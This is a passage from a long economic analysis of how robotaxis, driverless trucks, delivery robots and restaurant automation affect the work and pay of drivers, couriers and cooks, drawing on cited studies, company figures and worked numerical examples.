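Drivers describe larger losses. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some experienced drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy their earnings had fallen by 30–40% in a year, and that a union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay there. The Austin figures come from a handful of drivers whom the website chose to interview. But a driver's total earnings can fall far more than their hourly pay, because a shortage of trips may also mean fewer hours worth working.

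Another reason hourly pay is a weak measure of displacement is that the supply of ride-hailing drivers is highly elastic, according to evidence Hall cites. Small changes in pay bring many drivers in or send many away. When trips become scarce, some drivers stop working and leave more trips for the others, so hourly pay recovers. The lost work then appears as fewer drivers or fewer hours.

Surveys of employers' payrolls leave out the self-employed, so they can't show how many self-employed drivers have left the work, but tax records include them. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to study the arrival of ride-hailing apps, which led workers to enter the taxi industry much faster. A similar study of robotaxis could follow both the drivers who left and those who stayed.

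### Two causal studies from Asia

The strongest evidence that robotaxis reduce drivers' income comes from Wuhan. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income around the introduction of Apollo Go. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people exposed to a new development with the change among similar people who are not. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a weak economy, cancels out.

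Robotaxis cut taxi drivers' average daily income by an estimated 10.9% in the short run, probably by reducing demand. In a survey, the drivers also reported longer hours, more stress and lower job satisfaction. If they did work longer hours, their hourly income fell by more than 10.9%. The estimate depends on the two groups having followed the same trend beforehand, and it covers traditional taxis in one city, so it may not apply to Uber drivers in the United States.

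*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found contrary evidence among passengers on a large ride-hailing platform in Asia. Some customers had asked for either a robotaxi or an ordinary car, and which they got depended on availability at that moment, so the assignment was close to random. Customers who got a robotaxi then took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform. Even their requests for ordinary cars alone rose by 10.2%.

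On this evidence, robotaxis can increase the work for human drivers. But the increase occurred only in areas that robotaxis served, and part of it came from customers who switched from other platforms. Shen and colleagues also found more rides among customers who used only this platform, which suggests that the whole market grew. Their data do not cover taxis hailed in the street, so the platform's drivers could have gained work while taxi drivers in the same city lost it. Interest in the new technology may also fade.

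### Cheaper rides and the number of drivers

If robotaxis make rides cheaper, human drivers may get some of the extra business. Ride-hailing makes up only 0.4% of the trips Americans take, according to Hall, so it has plenty of room to grow.

Suppose all fares fall by 20% and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. Passengers then take 30% more rides, so 100 rides become 130. The table shows how many of those rides are left for human drivers at different robotaxi shares.

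| Robotaxis' share of rides | Rides with a human driver (100 before) | Fares from those rides (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 130 | 104 |
| 23% | 100 | 80 |
| 25% | 98 | 78 |
| 40% | 78 | 62 |

Human drivers therefore keep as many rides as before until robotaxis take about 23% of the market. Their income falls much sooner because each ride brings in 20% less. A fee cut as large as San Francisco's, from 19.0% to 10.2% of the fare, would offset a little under half of that loss.

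Hall reports that demand is highly inelastic in neighbourhoods where public transport is poor and few people own cars. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall in fares would produce only 110 rides, and if robotaxis took 25% of them, human drivers would have 83.

The larger problem with the example so far is its first assumption, because Waymo has usually charged more than its human competitors. Hall cites a price comparison by the company Obi in which Waymo rides cost 31–41% more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides in 2025. A later comparison in San Francisco, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, put Waymo about 13% above Uber and 27% above Lyft. Tesla charged $8.17 on average, about half Lyft's price, but its passengers waited more than 15 minutes for a car.

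If fares do not fall and no new customers arrive, the total number of rides stays the same, and a 15% robotaxi share leaves human drivers with 85 of every 100. The Asian study suggests that some new customers arrive even without a price cut, so human drivers could lose fewer rides.

Waymo's prices are also evidence about the human premium, because many of its customers have been paying extra to travel without a driver. Privacy and a liking for new technology may explain some of this. Kaplan and colleagues also cite research in which some women in one trial preferred driverless cars because taxi or ride-hailing drivers had assaulted them. Other people will not get into a robotaxi at any price, and in the Los Angeles survey, many residents doubted that the cars were safe.

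### Who does the rest of the driver's job

A taxi driver does more than drive. Kaplan and colleagues (2023) took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 experts on driverless services, then worked out who performs each function in the different kinds of taxi service.

| Task | Uber or Lyft | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
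| Answering passengers' questions | Driver and app | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with crashes and breakdowns | Driver | Field support agent |
| Helping disabled passengers, settling disputes | Driver | Nobody |
| Watching the car from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Helping passengers inside the car is the part of a driver's job that robotaxis do not cover. Engineers have designed ramps and systems for securing wheelchairs, but passengers have a wide range of disabilities, and a car that suited all of them could be too expensive. A company could put an attendant on board instead, but this would bring back much of the labour cost it had removed.

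Remote assistance is help from a person elsewhere when an autonomous car cannot proceed alone or requests a check. According to one interviewee, the car's camera views appear on a worker's screen within a couple of seconds, the worker answers a question about the scene, and the car continues to drive itself. This differs from teleoperation, in which the worker steers.

Waymo's cars in California needed this help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and roughly 1,760 times a day. If each request took two minutes, a hypothetical figure, the work would total 59 hours a day, or less than five seconds per ride. The actual staff time must be higher, because the company has to keep people on standby to respond at once when a car is stuck in traffic. Even so, remote assistance takes only a small fraction of the time a driver would spend.

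*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the costs of a robotaxi service and a traditional taxi service, using models built from observations and 27 interviews. Labour was still a significant cost for robotaxis, but their total operating costs were lower than those of taxis. If work moved from taxis to robotaxis, frontline jobs would fall by 57–76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay better.

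In the elasticity example, robotaxis take 40% of the 130 rides, or 52. At the model's ratios, those 52 rides would support as much frontline work as 12 to 22 rides with a human driver. Together with the 78 rides that people still drive, this would keep total frontline work at 90% to 100% of its original level. The loss is small only because the example assumes a large fall in fares. If the total stayed at 100 rides, the same robotaxi share would leave 70% to 77% of the work.

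Costs depend most on how far each car travels in a year and the share of that distance driven with paying passengers, so California's empty miles matter. If a mile costs the same with or without a passenger, a car that is empty for 47.9% of its miles has to recover $1.92 on each paid mile for every dollar a mile costs. At 41.1%, it would have to recover $1.70.

In a later paper, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston describe three ways firms regroup tasks into new jobs: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's job seems a clear case of distributing, since technicians, remote assistants and field agents now do its tasks. Kaplan et al. argue that studies of driving alone miss these changes in the rest of the service. This is a fair criticism of estimates that treat every driving job as lost, but the cost model still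 implies that when robotaxis take over rides, most of the frontline jobs those rides supported would disappear.

Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026). But many taxi and ride-hailing drivers are immigrants or members of racial minorities who cannot get full-time work elsewhere, and Kaplan and colleagues question whether they could realistically move into jobs at robotaxi firms.

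### Human drivers at busy times

Demand for taxis rises and falls through the day, but a robotaxi company has to buy its cars in advance. A hypothetical city might need 1,000 cars at six in the evening but only 400 for most of the day. If each car costs $60 a day to own, ownership adds $3 to the cost of each ride for a car that makes 20 rides a day, and $15 for a car needed only for four rides at the peak. Human drivers bring their own cars and can go home or work for someone else when business is slow.

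Researchers at the University of Maryland argue that a flexible supply of drivers will help ride-hailing platforms survive. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu modelled competition between a platform with independent drivers and a company that owns its robotaxis. In many larger markets, the platform ended up with more customers and higher profits, even when its costs were higher. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) explains that a platform can quickly attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission. A robotaxi company has to pay for each car it adds and keep paying when demand drops.

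Events since then fit parts of this account. The platforms' fees fell in all five robotaxi cities that Gridwise studied, though other causes are possible. In California, Waymo's fleet kept growing through July and August despite weak demand, whereas drivers on a ride-hailing platform would have worked less. The fleet's growth may be why so many of Waymo's miles were empty.

According to the paper, the platform would lose its advantage if robotaxi firms achieved very large cost savings. They had not done so by mid-2026, but cheaper cars and fewer support workers per car could change that. The model also concerns the survival of platforms, and a platform can survive without most of its drivers. Uber already offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, and it could use robotaxis for the steady demand and human drivers only at the busiest times. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in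 Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models such a market, in which a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand.

In a city that needs 1,000 cars at peak times, 400 robotaxis could cover the off-peak hours and leave 600 human drivers with a few hours' work in the evening. That might suit a student who wants extra money, but not someone who supports a family by driving full-time.

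Human drivers may also keep more of their work outside city centres. UCLA Anderson Review describes a simulation of New York in which a platform with 9,000 robotaxis and no human drivers served 84% of the people who asked for a ride. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square but by 13% in a neighbourhood of Staten Island, and waits in some suburbs grew by an average of 20 minutes. Human drivers could fill these gaps, though they would also find less work in places with few passengers.

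The platforms could lose some of their control over bookings. From January 2028, passengers in Austin and Atlanta will be able to order a Waymo directly instead of through Uber, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

### Legal limits and opposition

Governments can keep robotaxis out of cities where the technology could work. In 2025 New York let Waymo test eight cars in Manhattan and parts of Brooklyn, but the cars could not carry passengers, and the law still required a human operator. The city's taxi union opposed even the tests. Waymo had spent more than $630,000 lobbying city officials since 2020, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay*.

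California has been more permissive. In August 2026 its regulator allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, bringing the approved area to 18 counties.

London has many more drivers at risk than most American cities. It has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Self-driving taxis arrived there in September 2026, so any effect on those drivers' pay is still to come.

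Drivers in Wuhan were already worried about driverless taxis in 2024. Some had turned to ride-hailing after losing jobs in other industries, according to Fortune (2024), and a resident told the magazine that the government needed to balance technology with jobs. A ban on driverless taxis would protect such drivers while it lasted, but passengers would lose the service and any safety improvement it brought.

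One compromise would be to require platforms to combine driverless cars with human drivers. Uber, which long resisted stronger protection for its drivers, began working with American unions in 2026 to slow the spread of robotaxis. Such a requirement is among the rules it wants, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Ubers helomvändning*. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes the change more to competition from Waymo than to concern for workers. Uber already has the drivers such a rule would require, whereas Waymo would have to recruit them.

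## Truck drivers and delivery couriers

Freight usually reaches a customer in three stages. A truck hauls it along highways between cities, a truck or van carries it through city streets, and a courier takes it the last few metres to the door. Driverless trucks now do a little of the highway hauling. City streets are harder for a truck than for a robotaxi, because the truck also has to park and unload. At the door, the courier has to carry things and find the right person, which driving software cannot do.

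### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began commercial driverless truck trips between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. By that October it had reached 100,000 driverless miles, according to TribLive, and had five driverless trucks delivering freight regularly, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put the total above 250,000 miles in January 2026, and its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put it above 370,000 in April, on a network of 12 routes. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) put it at 440,000 by June. Between October and June, the pace fell from roughly 50,000 miles a month to about 35,000. A full-time long-haul driver covers around 100,000 miles a year, so in its first year the service did the work of four or five drivers.

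On many of these miles, an observer rode in the cab but did not drive. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another maker, International, that need no observer. It had 25 trucks running at the end of that month, but only a handful were the new model. It aimed to have 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks in all by the end of the year.

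Kodiak, Aurora's main American rival, started off public highways. By September 2025 it had supplied ten trucks that ran with nobody aboard to Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand to oil wells in Texas. The trucks had completed more than 5,200 hours of paid work by then, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Kodiak's highway service had not started by the end of October 2026. The company planned to begin before the end of the year by carrying IKEA goods between the Dallas and Houston areas, once it had completed its safety case, the documented argument that the system can operate safely in a defined setting. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, the case was 93% complete in early September, 96% at the end of the month and 99% on October 30. The trucks were already completing the Dallas–Houston run in September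 without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

Other companies are at a similar or earlier stage. Bot Auto, of Houston, made a test run with nobody aboard in July 2025. Volvo trucks with software from Waabi began hauling freight directly to customers' facilities in Texas in October 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Several Chinese companies, including Pony.ai and KargoBot, have worked on convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and driverless trucks follow. A convoy of five needs one driver instead of five, and that driver can deal with a breakdown or a police officer.

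### The cost of a mile

Aurora sells its self-driving system in two ways. It can run the whole haulage service, with its own trucks and insurance, or a carrier can buy the trucks and pay Aurora only for the software and support. It aims to charge more than $2 a mile for the full service and more than $0.85 for the driving system alone, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, put drivers' wages and benefits at about $1 a mile in 2024, out of a total cost of about $2.26. At 85 cents a mile, the system would save a carrier at most 15 cents, and less once the carrier pays people to do the driver's other tasks.

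A larger gain could come from driving each truck further. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty, while software can drive through the night. Aurora's trucks for the carrier Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week in spring 2026, which the company says comes to over 225,000 miles a year, more than twice what one driver covers. If a truck costs $40,000 a year to own, that is 40 cents a mile over 100,000 miles and 20 cents over 200,000. Adding this 20-cent saving to the savings from cheaper driving, the hypothetical carrier would save 35 cents a mile. Some of that saving would disappear because a truck driven twice as far wears out sooner.

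These are target prices, and Aurora's costs are still far above them. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned $1 million from hauling freight, spent $6 million providing the service, and spent another $195 million on research and development. Revenue doubled to $2 million in the second quarter, but the company lost $270 million. A fleet of 200 trucks would spread the cost of support staff and equipment over more vehicles, and Aurora expects its newest hardware to cost less than half as much as the previous version. No operator has yet shown that a driverless truck meets the break-even condition on a public highway.

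Carriers are nevertheless placing orders. Hirschbach Motor Lines has signed a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries due to start in 2027. DTL Transport has a binding agreement with Kodiak for 75 trucks, but no delivery schedule has been published. DTL specialises in cross-country runs by teams of two, who take turns driving so that the truck rarely stops. Each self-driving truck on those routes could replace two drivers.

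### Transfer hubs

In the transfer-hub model, a local driver takes a loaded trailer from a warehouse to a depot beside the highway. A driverless truck pulls it to a depot near the destination, where another local driver collects it. This keeps the driverless truck off city streets and lets the local drivers sleep at home.

Researchers have made several estimates of the work at stake in the United States:

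| Study | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Viscelli, *Driverless?* (2018) | 294,000 long-distance driving jobs | Machines take highway routes that suit hubs, and people keep local driving |
| Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) | 300,000 to 400,000 jobs | Only long-haul driving is at risk, because other drivers do too much besides driving |
| Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav, *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022) | 10% to 94% of long-haul drivers' hours | The low figure confines the trucks to southern states, and the high one lets them run everywhere in all weather |

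The range in the last row comes almost entirely from weather and geography. Aurora's routes are still in the southern half of the country, and in May 2026 the company was preparing software for heavier rain and more complicated roadworks. The 10% figure is therefore more realistic for the next few years.

Hubs create some local work, but much less than they remove. Consider a 600-mile trip with nine hours of highway driving and two hours in cities. Under the hub model, people still drive for two hours, and swapping trailers might add another hour, so the load needs three hours of drivers' time instead of eleven. Total work would stay the same only if there were 3.7 times as many loads. Viscelli also warned that the new local jobs could be worse than the old ones, because many drivers who move containers around ports are poorly paid contractors.

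The extra handling makes hubs expensive on short routes. If each trailer swap costs $35, the two swaps cost $70, and a route must be about 467 miles long for a saving of 15 cents a mile to cover them. The route from Dallas to Houston, at about 240 miles, would be too short.

This may be why the companies are trying to do without hubs. Aurora's trucks already drive seven miles of ordinary roads to and from the highway in Houston, and in May the company expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own facilities. The estimates in the table assume that people still do the driving at each end of a trip. If trucks can drive themselves from one warehouse to another, local drivers who serve warehouses near a highway will lose work too, and the first two estimates will be too low.

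### What else a truck driver does

Truck drivers have duties before, during and after a trip, and federal law requires some of them. A company that removes the driver must assign each one to someone else.

| Task | Who could do it with nobody aboard |
|---|---|
| Inspecting brakes, tyres and lights before leaving | A technician at the depot |
| Securing the load and rechecking it on the way | Warehouse staff, with a sealed trailer that needs no rechecking |
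| Refuelling | A worker at a depot or truck stop |
| Stopping at weigh stations | The truck itself, which Aurora began testing under supervision in 2026 |
| Signing for goods and settling errors in the paperwork | Dock staff and software |
| Changing a tyre or dealing with a breakdown | A mechanic sent from the nearest town |

Most of these tasks are easy to reassign on a fixed route between two large warehouses with staff at both ends. They are harder to reassign for a flatbed carrying steel beams, since the driver must check the chains within the first 50 miles and at regular intervals afterwards. If a truck breaks down at night in west Texas, a mechanic might take hours to arrive. Remote staff can help a truck choose a path around an obstacle, as they do for robotaxis, but tightening a chain requires someone at the truck.

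Carriers present the change as a better division of labour. Hirschbach's chief executive says the software will drive the longer and less desirable routes, and the president of the food distributor McLane Restaurant says its drivers will concentrate on the last mile and on dealing with customers. That is plausible at McLane, whose drivers deliver to restaurants, but this division offers less to a long-haul driver whose pay depends on miles.

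### Trucking law and the Teamsters

Trucking law is written for trucks with a person on board. For example, when a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to place warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, at specified distances along the road. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to accept flashing lights on the cab instead, but the agency refused in December 2024. In October 2025, under a new presidential administration, it gave Aurora a renewable three-month waiver.

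States decide whether a truck needs a person in the cab. Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017, which helps explain why so many of the early routes are there. California banned even tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations.

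The Teamsters, the main American union for truck drivers, want a trained person in every heavy truck. California's legislature twice passed bills that would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California asked a court to repeal the new testing rules. The union argues that the state's motor vehicle department did not study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks or properly weigh the danger to other road users. Because the case challenges the department's procedure, a victory might delay the trucks only until the department does that work. The federal transport secretary, Sean Duffy, wants a single national standard to replace state rules, and that could stop the union from winning restrictions state by state.

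A rule requiring a human operator would protect jobs more completely than retraining would, but it would also remove most of the reason to buy the system, because a carrier would pay $0.85 a mile for software on top of a driver's wages. The safety case for such a rule is stronger while the trucks' record is short. Aurora reports that its system has caused no collisions in 370,000 driverless miles. That is encouraging, but large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash only about once every 60 to 70 million miles, so Aurora's record is too short to show much about the risk of fatal crashes.

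### Trucks and vans in city streets

A 2026 study for the District of Columbia's transport department concluded that delivery trucks on dense city streets will probably need human drivers or on-board operators for the foreseeable future. The consultants Kimley-Horn and Associates conducted the study by examining cities where driverless vehicles are further along. The difficulties they identified include double-parked cars, cyclists, pedestrians and complicated kerb rules, according to WTOP's *As DC weighs robotaxis* (2026).

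The difficulty of driving is weak support for the forecast, since robotaxis already cope with cyclists and double-parked cars in San Francisco. Parking is a better reason, because a truck with a ton of drinks has to stop near the bar that ordered them, while a robotaxi can let a passenger out around the corner. Human drivers often park illegally and pay the fine. Driverless vehicles follow parking laws, and the study's forecasts include lower demand for parking enforcement as a result. A driverless truck that can't find a legal space may have to circle the block or deliver at night. Someone must also unload it, and if that person has to travel with the truck, removing the driver saves little.

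The study also found that driving jobs have not disappeared in cities with driverless vehicles. This does not show that drivers were unharmed, since they can lose pay or hours while the job survives, as taxi drivers in Wuhan did. Displacement cannot be tested in Washington, because its law requires an operator behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle. The study recommends that cities consider investing in retraining, and it predicts that driverless deliveries will bring groceries to neighbourhoods with few shops.

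### Robots, vans and drones for deliveries

Pavement robots are wheeled boxes, about knee-high or waist-high, that carry meals and groceries at walking speed. Starship Technologies had made more than nine million deliveries with about 2,700 robots by October 2025, many of them on American university campuses and in British and Finnish towns. For comparison, Americans receive more than 20 billion parcels a year.

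Delivery drones avoid the streets. Zipline, which started by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, passed two million deliveries in January 2026. Its newer drones hover over a garden and lower the goods on a line. In Shenzhen, the Chinese delivery company Meituan flies meals to kiosks where customers collect them. Both methods work only for light orders, and garden delivery doesn't work for people who live in blocks of flats.

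China has gone furthest with driverless vans. Neolix and Zelos have put thousands on the road, and parcel companies use many of them to carry goods from a depot to a neighbourhood parcel station. The van replaces the driver on a repeated route that has staff at both ends, much as a driverless highway truck does. A courier still takes parcels from the station to people's homes, or customers collect their own.

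Serve Robotics, an American maker of pavement delivery robots, has told investors that it aims for a cost of about $1 per delivery, but audited costs are hard to find. Pavement robots carry meals more often than parcels.

| Method | Cost per hour | Deliveries per hour | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel courier with a van | $40 | 20 | $2 |
| Meal courier with a car | $18 | 2 | $9 |
| Pavement robot, including supervision | $6 | 1.5 | $4 |

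The parcel courier costs the most per hour but the least per delivery, because one trip serves a whole street. The meal courier makes a separate trip for almost every customer, because hot food would get cold during twenty other deliveries. On these numbers, a robot could halve the cost of a meal delivery but would double the cost of a parcel delivery. Couriers for apps such as DoorDash are therefore more at risk from pavement robots than UPS drivers are.

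### The last few metres

A courier delivering to a block of flats may have to find somewhere to stop, open a gate, read a faded list of names, climb three flights of stairs and decide whether a neighbour can be trusted with the parcel. None of these steps is difficult for a person, but every building combines them differently. Wheeled robots cannot climb ordinary stairs, and a machine with legs and an arm would cost far more than a few dollars per delivery could justify.

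Driverless vans do not free much of a courier's time either. Suppose a courier drives for three hours of an eight-hour shift and spends the other five on foot. Software could take over the driving, which is 37.5% of the shift, but the courier would still have to ride between stops. The employer saves time only if the courier can sort parcels on the way, or if the van can move up the street by itself while the courier walks from house to house.

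Companies can avoid the problem by changing where the delivery ends. A robot can stop at the kerb and message the customer, who then walks the last few metres in place of a courier. Students collecting a burrito may not mind, but this fails for customers who cannot manage the stairs or are at work when the robot arrives. Parcel lockers, which are common in Poland, go further and save a great deal of labour without any robot, because a courier can leave dozens of parcels in one predictable place.

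### Employment and pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy truck driving jobs in 2024, with median pay of about $57,000 a year. It counted roughly a million jobs driving light delivery trucks and vans, which paid about $44,000. The second count leaves out most couriers who work through apps, because they are self-employed.

Automation cannot yet have noticeably changed these national figures. If Aurora reaches 200 trucks and each covers 200,000 miles a year, they will do the work of about 400 drivers, or 0.02% of the heavy-truck workforce. A freight slump that began in 2022 had a far larger effect on trucking jobs. UPS cut about 34,000 driver and warehouse jobs in 2025, mainly because it was carrying fewer parcels for Amazon and closing buildings. The cuts were also partly due to machines that sort parcels in warehouses.

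Not every driverless truck would displace a driver. Paxton writes that carriers increasingly struggle to hire drivers despite good wages, because the hours are long and the work is hard. A driverless truck that takes a route no one wants fills a vacancy, but it also removes a reason for the carrier to raise pay on that route, so drivers could lose from automation even without layoffs.

The consultancy McKinsey projects that 13% of heavy trucks on American roads will drive themselves by 2035, according to TribLive. Their share of freight could be higher, since a truck that runs day and night covers more miles. If each driverless truck drove twice as far as an ordinary one, 13% of the trucks would cover about 23% of the miles. Reaching 13% would take hundreds of thousands of driverless trucks. The contractor fitting Aurora's self-driving system to International trucks is starting with capacity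 for 1,000 a year. A factory for the next generation of hardware is due to begin production in the second half of 2027 and is meant to supply tens of thousands of trucks.

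## Restaurant cooks and servers

Most restaurant workers do more than one task during a shift. The person who takes an order at a burger restaurant may also cook fries, bag the food and mop the floor. Machines can now do part of almost every restaurant task, but each machine usually handles only one task, and most of them are in fast food.

| Task | What machines do in 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
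| Ordering | Kiosks, apps and AI voice systems take orders | Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Taco Bell |
| Preparation | A machine cuts and cores avocados | Chipotle, as a test |
| Cooking | Robot arms fry food, and other machines stir rice or pasta in a wok | A small number of restaurants |
| Assembly | Conveyor lines fill bowls, and robot arms fill trays | About 20 Sweetgreen restaurants, and meal factories |
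| Carrying | Wheeled robots bring plates to the table | Casual restaurants in Japan, China and Europe |
| Clearing | Wheeled robots take dirty dishes back to the kitchen | The same restaurants |
| Cleaning | Machines wash dishes, but people wipe tables and scrub fryers | Most restaurants |
| Hosting | Robots greet guests and show them the way | Some hotels and cruise ships |

### Fryer robots and salad lines

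The Californian company Miso Robotics introduced Flippy, a robot arm that turned burgers, in 2017 and moved it to the fryer two years later. The current version fries and portions more than 40 menu items and, according to *Restaurant Business*, can process 100 baskets an hour. Rogelberg (2026, *Meet your new robot fry cooks*) reports that it costs a restaurant about $5,000 a month. Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, says this is less than a worker would cost and that the robot can double a cook's output.

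At $20 an hour, $5,000 a month pays for 250 hours of work, or a little over eight hours a day. A restaurant that keeps someone at the fryer from morning until midnight could save money by automating the job, but one where frying takes up half of one person's shift would lose money. Doubling the output adds value only if customers order more fries.

Few restaurants have adopted Flippy, Miso's frying robot. Miso had 14 robots in use at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier, and its partnerships with CaliBurger and Panera have ended. Bova had earlier reported in *White Castle's New Robot Employee Wants to Know If You Want Fries* that 100 White Castle restaurants were getting one. In March 2026 the robots passed a total of five million baskets fried, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026). Working 16 hours a day at full speed,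 14 robots would fry that many in about seven months. Flippy has been frying since 2019, so the robots have probably run far below their capacity.

Hull also says that an arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and costs 80% less today, or about $16,000. A restaurant pays that much in rent in just over three months, so most of the rent must cover other costs, such as installation, repairs, software and the company's overheads.

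The salad chain Sweetgreen automated a whole assembly line with its Infinite Kitchen, in which a conveyor carries bowls past machines that add the ingredients. Staff prepare the food and deal with customers. Sweetgreen bought the system's developer, Spyce, for $70 million in 2021, according to Verdict Foodservice, and Restaurant Business counted the system in 20 of the chain's roughly 270 restaurants. The company says these restaurants need fewer employees. Its chief executive, Jonathan Neman, says the system also brings faster output, better margins and "near perfect" accuracy, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Sale Closes for Sweetgreen’s Spyce*.

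In November 2025, Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce, its kitchen automation business, to Wonder, which runs several restaurant brands from shared kitchens. Sweetgreen received $100 million in cash and Wonder shares valued at $86.4 million. The sale is weak evidence that the machines failed, because Sweetgreen can still buy them at cost plus about 5%, and Wonder wants them in half of its new kitchens from 2027, according to Food On Demand. Sweetgreen no longer has to pay to develop them. A hypothetical development cost of $10 million a year would come to $500,000 per restaurant if spread over 20 restaurants, but only $20,000 if spread over 500.

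### Why robot arms suit meal factories

Robot arms have done better in factories that make ready meals. Chef Robotics, of San Francisco, rents out arms that use cameras and AI to scoop food into trays. The arms have handled more than 120 million servings. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) gives results from two customers. Café Spice doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67%. Amy's Kitchen reported a 17% rise in labour productivity, which means about 15% fewer hours of work for the same number of meals. Labour productivity is a better guide to jobs than output per line, which can also rise when a line runs faster or has more workers.

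Volume explains much of the difference. Suppose a robot arm costs $60,000 a year, as Flippy does. In a restaurant that sells 400 portions a day, it adds 41 cents to the cost of each one. In a factory that fills 10,000 trays a day for 250 days a year, it adds about 2 cents per tray.

Factory work also changes less often. A line may fill the same tray for hours, whereas a restaurant cook has to leave out the onions for one customer and add cheese for the next. Even people find this difficult. For its *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), Intouch Insight sent paid testers to 13 American chains and found that 43% of the inaccurate orders involved a special request that staff had got wrong.

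Workers on a factory line stay at fixed stations, so if one of them scoops rice all day, a robotic arm that scoops rice can do the whole job. A fry cook wraps burgers or restocks cups between baskets, and the restaurant still needs someone to do that after it installs a frying robot. Many kitchens are also so cramped that a large machine gets in the way of the people around it.

### Restaurants built around robots

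Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants need to redesign the whole system to benefit from robots. Several companies have tried, including Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan that used an industrial robot arm to prepare its dishes. It closed within a year and reopened as a sandwich shop with more human staff.

Zume, a California company, raised hundreds of millions of dollars to make pizza with robots and bake it in trucks on the way to customers. Melted cheese slid around as the trucks moved. Zume stopped making pizza in January 2020, switched to packaging and closed in 2023.

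The trucks were an engineering problem, but the potential savings were also small. If a robot saves one minute of work per pizza at $20 an hour, it saves 33 cents on a $15 pizza. That saving will not bring customers back if they prefer another restaurant's pizza. When sales are poor, a restaurant can cut its cooks' shifts but not the cost of its robots.

Small businesses have the least to gain from automation. Svanberg's group at MIT gives the example of a bakery with five workers who each earn $48,000. Automating a visual check that takes 6% of their time would save about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost.

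### Ordering kiosks

Fast-food chains have automated ordering much further than cooking. The share of McDonald's restaurants with touch-screen kiosks rose from 20% in 2017 to 75% in 2019, according to Econlife (2021). At a kiosk, as at a supermarket self-checkout, the customer does the cashier's work. The machine doesn't need a robotic arm or camera, and orders can't be misheard because customers enter them on a screen.

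Ordering kiosks are also cheap. *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at upwards of $5,000. A restaurant pays about as much for one month of the kitchen robot Flippy, but it buys the kiosk once and can use it for years. At a Taco Bell the researchers visited in Santa Cruz, California, customers could order only at the kiosks, and no other menu was on display.

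### AI voices at the drive-through

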